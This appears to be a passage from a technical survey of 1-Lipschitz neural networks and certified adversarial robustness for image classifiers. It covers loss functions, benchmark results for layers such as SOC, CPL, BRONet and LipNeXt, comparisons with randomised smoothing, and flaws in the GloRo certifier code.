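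The argument doesn't extend directly to networks with several outputs, because a list of scores has no maximum or minimum in the sense that the proof needs. Brau and colleagues know of no theorem for this case. For certification, training a separate network for each class avoids the gap. If each score approximates half the signed distance to the edge of its class's region, the margin approximates the exact distance. The missing theorem concerns a single network whose scores are jointly 1-Lipschitz, which most designs use.

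For perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, some network designs have a proven limit on the radius they can certify. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues consider inputs made of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in this norm, so there is a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a certified radius of ½ on every input. But on some datasets of this kind, networks that combine norm-limited linear layers with activations acting on one number at a time can't exceed a radius of 1/(2d), however large the network is.

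A network can detect whether any of 100 binary inputs is 1 by thresholding their average or their maximum. The average is 0 if no input is 1 and 0.01 if one is, so a threshold halfway between certifies a radius of 0.005. The maximum is 0 or 1, so a halfway threshold certifies 0.5. Networks under the ℓ∞ limit can't approximate the maximum well, even with the absolute value as their activation. Euclidean networks can sort using the absolute value and a 45° rotation, but the ℓ∞ limit forbids that rotation because the absolute values in each of its rows sum to 1.41. MaxMin networks can represent the maximum, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that they need a depth proportional to d for some functions of d zeros and ones.

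### Learning from a finite sample

Training has to find a good function from a limited number of examples. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy. Such a network therefore has enough capacity to memorise its training images, so high training accuracy doesn't show that it will classify new images correctly.

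They prove that, for a suitable loss, the average over the training set converges to the average over new data as the training set grows. They also bound the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of examples that guarantees a low error on new data grows with this dimension. For 1-Lipschitz functions that abstain when the score is below m in size, it is at most

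(3/m)^d · vol(X)/vol(B),

where X is the set of possible inputs and B is the unit ball. This bound doesn't depend on the network's size, from which they conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as one likes without risk of overfitting if m is chosen well. However, the bound is exponential in the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 images and m = 0.5, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰, so it gives no practical assurance for a training set of 50,000 images.

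von Berg and colleagues argue that robustness in fact requires large networks. They measure it by class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their theorem considers a finite family of classifiers and takes p to be the logarithm of their number, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If even the best classifier in the family has some error on new data, and a classifier fits the training set clearly better than that error rate, then with high probability its average distance is at most of order

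√(p/(nd)),

or of order 1/√d if that is larger. Large distances therefore need about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. With only as many parameters as images, the average distance would be at most of order 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, on a scale where inputs have length 1.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. If images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, that smaller number replaces d, and the required size drops.

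The theorem also assumes that the best classifier in the family makes errors, because the labels contain noise or the family is too limited. It describes what it takes to fit the examples that classifier gets wrong without moving the boundary close to the data, so it doesn't apply when some classifier in the family makes no errors. It doesn't prove that 154 million parameters would be enough. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that stability increased with network width.

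### How the loss chooses between accuracy and radius

An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores, even when its predictions are already correct. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving this loss to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores, so the loss has to suit the margins the network can reach.

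For two classes with a single score f and a label y of 1 or −1, the hinge loss is

max(0, m − y f(x)).

On the four inputs in the table above, for m between 0.2 and 0.6, the 1-Lipschitz score with the lowest average loss has y f = m on the outer inputs and 0.4 − m on the inner ones. With m = 0.3, it classifies all four correctly, with radii of 0.3 for the outer inputs and 0.1 for the inner ones. With m = 0.5, y f rises to 0.5 on the outer inputs but falls to −0.1 on the inner ones, which are misclassified. Minimizing the average loss favors the outer inputs because the inner ones make up only 40% of the data.

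Cross-entropy with a temperature, log(1 + e^(−τ y f)), behaves similarly. Below τ ≈ 1.7, the score with the lowest loss misclassifies the inner inputs, and above it, the score with the lowest loss classifies all four inputs correctly. The default of τ = 1 therefore produces an inaccurate classifier in this example, even though a perfect one exists. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy reported by others to this default. They reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network after tuning the loss for accuracy.

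As τ approaches zero, cross-entropy behaves like the loss −y f, whose minimizer has the largest average certified radius if errors count as negative radii. On the four inputs, this average is 0.28 for the straight score and 0.2 for the accurate score, so the straight score has the lower loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that the minimizer can classify almost at chance level even when the classes don't overlap. The HKR loss adds α times the hinge loss to −y f, the combination that the one-class method used earlier. With m = 0.2, the accurate score has the lower HKR loss once α exceeds 0.5. On CIFAR-10, changing the parameters of these losses to raise clean accuracy lowered robust accuracy.

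With more than two classes, the losses compare the correct class's score f_y with the scores of the other classes. In the table below, ε is the target radius, l is the predicted class and K_ij is the Lipschitz constant of f_i − f_j. K_ij is at most √2 if the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hinge | Σ_{j≠y} max(0, m − f_y + f_j) |
| Cross-entropy with offset u and temperature t | −t log p, where p is the softmax probability of class y after subtracting u from f_y and dividing all scores by t |
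| GloRo | Cross-entropy with an extra class whose score is max_{j≠l} (f_j + ε K_lj) |
| EMMA | Cross-entropy after adding r_j K_yj to each rival score, where r_j is (f_y − f_j)/K_yj, limited to the range from 0 to ε |
| Logit annealing | −t (1 − p)^β log p, with p as in the second row |

The temperature t divides the scores, so it corresponds to 1/τ above. In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo, which adds a class that stands for "not certified at ε" and has the highest score exactly when the certificate falls short of the target. EMMA instead raises each rival class's score only by as much as the network can currently certify against that class, so the task gets harder as the network improves. Lai and colleagues introduced logit annealing together with their block reflector layers.

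The losses differ in how they divide the training effort between inputs. Consider two classes and three inputs with f_y − f_j equal to −0.2 (misclassified), 0.3 (correct, but short of the target) and 1.0 (comfortably certified). With a 1-Lipschitz score vector, a target radius of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of about 0.7. The entries show how fast the loss falls as each margin grows:

| Loss | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
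|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, m = 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, u = 0, t = 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy, u = 0.7, t = 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Cross-entropy, u = 0.7, t = 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GloRo, ε = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| EMMA, ε = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Logit annealing, u = 0.7, t = 0.25, β = 5 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.001 |

Without an offset, the misclassified input accounts for 73% of the total effort. An offset of 0.7 lowers its share to 48% and raises the share of the input at 0.3 from 25% to 41%, which favours certified accuracy over clean accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 then spreads the effort more evenly and increases the share of the input that already meets the target from 11% to 25%. Effort on that input can increase the average radius but not certified accuracy at 0.5.

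GloRo's loss pushes the correct score up less than half as strongly for the misclassified input as for the one at 0.3. When the prediction is wrong, the extra class's score rises with the correct class's score, which cancels much of the benefit of raising the correct score. Logit annealing has almost no further effect on an input that is well past the target. Enlarging one margin can shrink another in a network with limited slope, so this leaves more room to enlarge the margins of inputs that still fall short.

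Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius into the loss directly. They add a penalty, with weight λ, that shrinks as the certified radius grows, and apply it only to correctly classified inputs. A larger λ favours radius over accuracy. The exact radius is the smallest of several ratios and has kinks, so they replace it with the smooth lower bound

−(1/t) log Σ_{j≠y} exp(−t (f_y − f_j)/K_yj),

in which a larger t makes the approximation sharper. For C classes, it understates the radius by at most log(C − 1)/t. With ten classes and t = 10, that is up to 0.22, a large error for a target of 0.5, while t = 100 reduces it to 0.022.

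## Benchmark results on clean and certified accuracy

Researchers use standard datasets to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is built to provide certificates, because the theorems don't determine this loss for real photographs. For years their results were hard to compare. Each new layer came with its own network, loss function and training time, and larger networks or longer training often improve the results regardless of the layer. In 2024, Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences by putting seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer into the same convolutional network and training each version for the same number of hours on the same processor.

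### Seven layers with equal training time

The seven layers were AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC. Every network used MaxMin activations, the same optimiser and cross-entropy with an offset. The networks came in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 processor. With a fixed time limit, slower layers and larger networks get fewer passes through the data. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay, and kept the one with the highest certified robust accuracy at 36/255 on held-out training images.

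The table gives certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training, with clean accuracy in brackets, for the best model size for each layer type. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger ones.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% (76.9%) | 34.9% (47.3%) | 21.2% (32.1%) | 78.4% (83.6%) |
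| CPL | 65.2% (76.8%) | 33.2% (45.2%) | 20.3% (29.8%) | 82.4% (86.5%) |
| LOT | 64.6% (76.6%) | 32.5% (45.2%) | 21.9% (32.5%) | – |
| SLL | 62.8% (75.3%) | 30.5% (42.8%) | 18.8% (27.9%) | 78.0% (83.4%) |
| AOL | 61.5% (73.7%) | 31.4% (44.3%) | 21.0% (30.3%) | 79.9% (83.7%) |
| BCOP | 61.5% (74.6%) | 31.2% (43.7%) | 17.2% (27.6%) | 80.1% (84.5%) |
| Cayley | 61.1% (74.2%) | 30.5% (43.9%) | 19.5% (29.6%) | 75.8% (81.2%) |

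SOC did best on the two CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. The gap between the best and worst layer was about five points on CIFAR-10. Each configuration has only one reported result, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance. The second-largest networks usually did better than the largest, which were trained for fewer passes through the data in the time available.

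The best choice also depends on the available time and memory. A CPL network took only slightly longer per epoch than one with ordinary convolutions, and a SOC network took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower, and the largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL in general and for larger images, SOC when neither training nor inference time matters much, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast, because these two add nothing to inference time. They also warned that CPL is sensitive to its initial weights, and they ran into numerical errors when training the small CPL network on CIFAR-100 for 10 and 24 hours. The speed ranking is now partly out of date, because Boissin and colleagues published more efficient versions of BCOP and SOC in 2025.

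Prach and colleagues attribute the accuracies to how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a skip connection or an equivalent, and AOL and LOT start training as the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. This explanation fits the highest and lowest CIFAR-10 accuracies, but LOT beat SLL on all three datasets that had results for both, and BCOP slightly beat AOL on Imagenette.

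Preserving the gradient norm had no visible effect on the ranking. AOL, CPL and SLL can shorten gradients, but Prach and colleagues found no sign that this hurt their results, and CPL came second on both CIFAR datasets. High certified accuracy apparently doesn't require preserving the gradient norm, although an exact certificate may.

### How small a radius of 36/255 is

On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the customary radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. On the scale of stored images, from 0 to 255, it is 36 brightness levels. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of this length that is spread evenly changes each value by

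36/√3072 ≈ 0.65 levels.

An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 color image, changes each value by about 0.65 levels, which is less than the one-level step between stored pixel values. An attacker limited to whole levels could change 1,296 values by one level each, since √1296 = 36, or a single value by 36 levels. The largest radius in most tables, 108/255, spread the same way, changes each value by just under two levels.

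On larger images, the same radius is spread over more values. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a radius of 36/255 is an average change of 0.09 levels. A radius of 1 at that size is an average change of 0.66 levels, almost the same as 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

Two later systems, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026), raised the figures considerably. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from block reflector layers. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, replaces convolutions with shifts and orthogonal matrices. Both groups also trained some networks on additional images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. The additional images for BRONet numbered 4 million for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet.

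The last three columns give certified robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
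| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | No | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
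| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | No | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
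| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The largest CIFAR-10 network in the table classifies 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly. The best network in the 2024 comparison reached 76.9%, and the unitary-gradient network reached 72.7% at the same image size in 2023. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues includes a unitary-gradient network in their main comparisons, so these tables don't show how it would perform with more parameters and data.

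LipNeXt's lead depends on the radius. Among networks trained without generated images, it ranks third in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, behind a large AOL network from 2022 (49.0%) and an SLL network (47.1%). Hu and colleagues name only the AOL network as an exception, though their table includes both. On CIFAR-100, the SLL design ties with LipNeXt at 22.2%. Both older networks have much lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 71.6% for AOL and 73.3% for SLL, so they strike a different balance between clean and certified accuracy.

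The 55.2% certified accuracy for the largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-100 looks odd. It drops by 16 points at the next radius, while no other CIFAR-100 network in the table loses more than 12.7 points over that step. The figure may be correct, but waiting for a replication would be wise.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of about 3 points at 36/255. They get it by comparing LipNeXt with BRONet trained without generated images. Against BRONet trained with them, the 2-billion-parameter network is ahead by only 0.5 points, and the 1-billion-parameter network is slightly behind. BRONet has 86 million parameters, so 2 million generated images did about as much for it as making the network more than ten times larger did for LipNeXt. (The clean accuracies differ more, with 57.0% for the largest LipNeXt and 52.3% for BRONet.)

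### The price of a larger radius

Hu and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks for a radius of 1, the usual target in work on randomised smoothing. They set the largest radius that training aims for to 1.5 times the radius in the test, so the same architecture appears twice with different goals:

| Network | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
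|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51M | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 1B | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LiResNet is an earlier residual network that estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block and penalises it in the loss. Its clean accuracy dropped by 27 points when the training target changed from 36/255 to 1, compared with 16 points for the largest LipNeXt network. These drops are about the most direct measure in the benchmarks of how much clean accuracy is lost by training for greater robustness, since each comparison uses the same network and images and changes only the training target.

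The LipNeXt networks lose less accuracy at the larger radius, so part of the loss must come from the network or its training rather than from the images. LipNeXt is also about 20 to 40 times larger than LiResNet here, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. It is not known how much of the remaining 16 points better designs could recover.

### What produced the gains

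A new system usually changes the layer, loss, size and training data all at once. The two papers contain enough experiments to separate some of these effects on CIFAR-10. Each row of the table changes one thing, except the last, which changes the architecture, loss and training recipe together.

| Change | Setting | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest to strongest of seven layer types | LiResNet architecture, with generated images | 76.4% → 78.3% | 52.2% → 54.5% |
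| Adding the logit annealing loss | BRONet, 68M, no generated images | 70.2% → 70.6% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Adding generated images | BRONet, 68M | 70.6% → 78.3% | 42.5% → 54.5% |
| Adding generated images | LipNeXt, 256M | 73.2% → 79.2% | 43.3% → 54.9% |
| From 64M to 256M parameters | LipNeXt, no generated images | 71.2% → 73.2% | 45.9% → 43.3% |
| From 256M to 512M parameters | LipNeXt, with generated images | 79.2% → 81.7% | 54.9% → 55.8% |
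| From BRONet to LipNeXt | About 65M parameters, no generated images | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.5% → 45.9% |

Generated images made by far the largest difference, raising certified accuracy by 6 to 8 points at 36/255 and by about 12 points at 108/255. In their review, Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points in some cases, which matches the results at 36/255 but is lower than the gain at 108/255.

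The layer type mattered much less. Lai and colleagues held the rest of the design nearly constant, and only 1.9 points separated the best layer from the worst at 36/255. The order also differed from the 2024 CIFAR-10 results. Cayley rose from last to within 0.6 points of the top, and LOT fell from third to last. Some of this comes from differences in network depth imposed by memory limits. Even so, the order changes too much with the surrounding network to support a general ranking of layers.

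Logit annealing hardly changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, though in a smaller BRONet it lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by two points. It helped more on ImageNet, where BRONet trained without generated images gained 1.2 points at 36/255 and 2.1 points at each of the two larger radii. The loss puts less weight on images that already have a large margin, which may help more when a network has 1,000 classes to separate and little spare capacity.

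At equal size, LipNeXt beat BRONet in certified accuracy by 0.6 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Most of its parts contribute about a point each. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% when Hu and colleagues stopped resetting the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each epoch, to 72.4% without the step averaging that steadies training, and to 72.1% without the learned position values. Replacing the partial absolute value with MaxMin lowered it by 0.5 points. Removing the shifts lowered it much more, to 53.6%, because a LipNeXt network can't combine information from different pixels without them.

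### Why robustness takes more data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust accuracy. They prove that a dataset can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but too small to learn a robust one, even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Such a classifier must exist for many image tasks, because people classify images accurately and small perturbations don't fool them. Networks also learn accurate classifiers from the available image data.

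Their proof constructs a task in which each input has d numbers:

1. The first d − 1 numbers are each +1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary rule assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations.
2. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant δ.
3. A classifier that reads only the sign of the last number is always right, and a learning algorithm can simply output it. But an attacker can set that number to zero with a change of size δ.
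4. A robust classifier has to use the other numbers. The rule has no pattern, so a training example reveals the label of its own combination and nothing about the rest.

For n training examples, Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23. This gives about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. A robust classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, stays below 51%. Yet a classifier that implemented the correct rule would classify every input correctly under any perturbation shorter than 1.

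So a trade-off can arise even when the classes are well separated and a perfect robust classifier exists. More data would eventually remove it, and Prach and Lampert prove a matching result for ℓ∞ perturbations of inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube. If some classifier is robust to perturbations of size δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example to reach 99% robust accuracy at δ/2. Collecting that many examples is infeasible for images, where d is in the thousands.

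Classifying real photographs is less extreme than this task because photographs have patterns, but Prach and Lampert found signs of the same problem. CIFAR-10 contains directions along which the images hardly vary, and an ordinary network that sees only those directions still classifies well. A small perturbation can erase such details, so a robust network cannot rely on them. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the training images robustly and can learn classifiers that are accurate on new images, but the networks failed to learn classifiers that are robust on new images.

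According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% of certified robust accuracy. Gains can't continue at this rate for long. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 makes the set 81 times as large, which is about 6.3 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, BRONet would have gained about 32 points and ended above 100%.

It gained 7.7 points at 36/255, or about 1.2 per doubling. The same calculation gives about 2.0 points per doubling on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on ImageNet, where the generated images grew the training set to only about 2.6 times its original size. A diffusion model learns from existing photographs, so its images probably repeat much of their content, and 4 million new photographs might help much more. The gains may also shrink as accuracy rises. The figures don't show which explanation matters more.

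### Larger networks

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows, up to one or two billion parameters. This would be new, because earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks gained little from size. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters had a certified accuracy of 23.2% at radius 36/255, while a 39-million-parameter network of sandwich layers had 24.7%.

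They tested the claim on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. In the first series, they kept 32 layers and increased the width, the number of channels. In the second, they kept the width at 2,048 and increased the depth. Every step in either series roughly doubles the number of parameters:

| Series | Certified robust accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|
| Width 1,024 to 4,096 | 22.9%, 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2%, 30.0% |
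| Depth 8 to 128 | 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2%, 26.9%, 26.8% |

Each increase in width added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Successive increases in depth added 2.3, 1.5, 0.7 and finally 0 points. The claim therefore holds for width but not for depth. When Hu and colleagues fixed the total at one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result, but all the depths they tried were within 1.4 points of one another.

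Going from one to two billion parameters on the full ImageNet dataset, again by widening the network, added 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255, and doubled the training time per epoch. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the gains from scaling are starting to shrink.

On small datasets, enlarging a network without adding data can lower its certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall further in still larger networks while clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved both accuracies, which fits Prach and Lampert's argument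 that data is the main limit.

### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches to certified robustness in the Euclidean norm. The results for BRONet and LipNeXt don't include smoothed classifiers, but a rough comparison with them is possible on ImageNet because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

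Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, whose 2019 paper derived the radius formula for Gaussian noise, reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 using randomized smoothing. The largest LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 36/255 certifies 41.2% at that radius, which is also the most it could certify at 0.5. The one trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, and its certified accuracy can't exceed that at any radius. Both networks therefore certify less at 0.5 than smoothing did in 2019. Carlini and co-workers later raised the smoothing result to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

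The comparison favours smoothing in some respects. Its certificates are probabilistic, and Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they still consider too high for systems whose security depends on the guarantee. They also note that most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because certification is slow. With 1,000 images, a result near 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

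The confidence requirement makes certification computationally demanding. If all the noisy copies of an image receive the same class, 1,000 copies give 99.9% confidence that the true vote share is at least 0.993, and the certified radius is 2.46σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 3.81σ at the same confidence. Certifying a radius of 1 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.41 with 1,000 copies and 0.26 with 100,000. Using fewer copies to certify the same radius requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

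Smoothing certifies more of ImageNet at radii around 0.5, so it is the better choice for a system that can run thousands of passes per image and tolerate a small failure rate. Lipschitz-constrained networks are better when the system needs an immediate answer or a guarantee without a failure probability. These networks have their best results at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, but a fair comparison there would need smoothed classifiers trained on the same data, because generated images alone add 6 to 8 points.

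### Adversarial training

The strongest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy under attack. This figure isn't directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255, because the two measure different things. Brau and colleagues don't give a norm or radius for the 74%, but the usual test for such networks uses the ℓ∞ norm and lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels.

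On a 32 × 32 image, an attacker in that test can produce a perturbation with a Euclidean length of

8/255 · √3072 ≈ 1.74,

about 12 times the radius of 36/255. A Euclidean certificate would have to reach 1.74 to cover every such perturbation, and the CIFAR-10 results for BRONet and LipNeXt stop at 0.42. The ℓ∞ test doesn't cover everything within 36/255 either, because it rules out changing a single value by 36 levels. So neither accuracy can be converted into the other.

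Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are not directly comparable, even with the same norm and radius, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. If an adversarially trained network scored 80% under attack and another network had a certified accuracy of 75% at the same radius, the certified network could still be more robust.

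More data and computation can also improve adversarial training only up to a point. The study behind the 74% result fitted a curve to its measurements, and the curve levels off at about 90%. According to Brau and colleagues, closing the gap between 74% and 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times the computation used for the 74% network.

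## Checks of whether certificates hold in running code

The certificate theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but the certified accuracies in the benchmarks come from programs that round. A program that underestimates the Lipschitz constant or rounds its scores can report a radius that the theorem doesn't support.

Suppose a unitary-gradient network has a margin of 0.7 at some input, and the code reports a radius of 0.7 because it assumes that score differences have a Lipschitz constant of 1.00. If the true constant is 1.05, the guaranteed radius is only 0.7/1.05 ≈ 0.667, so a perturbation of length 0.68 might change the class.

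If a bound is loose, an overstated radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A tight bound leaves less room for overstatement. The unitary-gradient network's certified radii were typically 0.96 times the length of the smallest perturbation found. An error that inflated them by 5% would raise that ratio to 0.96 × 1.05 ≈ 1.01, so a typical certificate would extend past a known adversarial example.

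### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the 2021 training method that adds a class for "not certified":

- A safeguard against division by zero made the estimated Lipschitz constant too small for layers with small weights.
- The code mishandled ties. It certified outputs whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such inputs lie on the decision boundary.
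- Rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero for networks with extremely small weights, which made every radius unlimited.

To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and altered its weights without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. The GloRo code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. The true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 13.2% (1,318 of the 10,000 test images).

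The reported figure was suspicious in itself, because it was only 0.03 points below clean accuracy even though the network had no robust training. DeepFool needed a median perturbation of only 0.97 to fool the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues tested with images of the same size.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. They proved that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, every input that produces those scores keeps its class under all perturbations of size up to ε. The proof covers the code that bounds the spectral norms, multiplies them and compares the result with the margin. It assumes a few textbook facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the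 spectral norm.

The program calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic adds no uncontrolled rounding error. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds. On networks with unmanipulated weights, the program's certified robust accuracy was at most 0.22 points below the GloRo code's.

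The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it can't check the convolutional networks in the benchmarks. Its specification also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The GloRo code estimates spectral norms by power iteration, as spectral normalisation does. For a matrix M, the estimate is the factor ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ by which M stretches one vector v, so it approaches the norm from below. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that M stretches most, the iteration may never converge to that direction.

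Gram iteration, which the Dafny program uses, replaces the matrix M itself by MᵀM at each step. This squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For a matrix with singular values 1.05 and 1, and a starting vector with equal parts in both directions, the estimates are:

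| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 1.450 |
| 3 | 1.032 | 1.075 |
| 6 | 1.038 | 1.050 |

Gram iteration takes more computation per step because it multiplies whole matrices. To keep the numbers manageable, Tobler and colleagues rescale the matrix and truncate its entries to 16 decimal places after each step. They then add a bound on the truncation error so that the result remains an upper bound.

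Doing this in exact fractions took most of the 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead ran the matrix products in float64, the standard 64-bit number format, and added a proven bound on their rounding errors. This took 19.5 seconds on a laptop for the CIFAR-10 network. On the three image networks tested with both this method and the Dafny program, the bounds for each layer differed by less than one part in ten billion.

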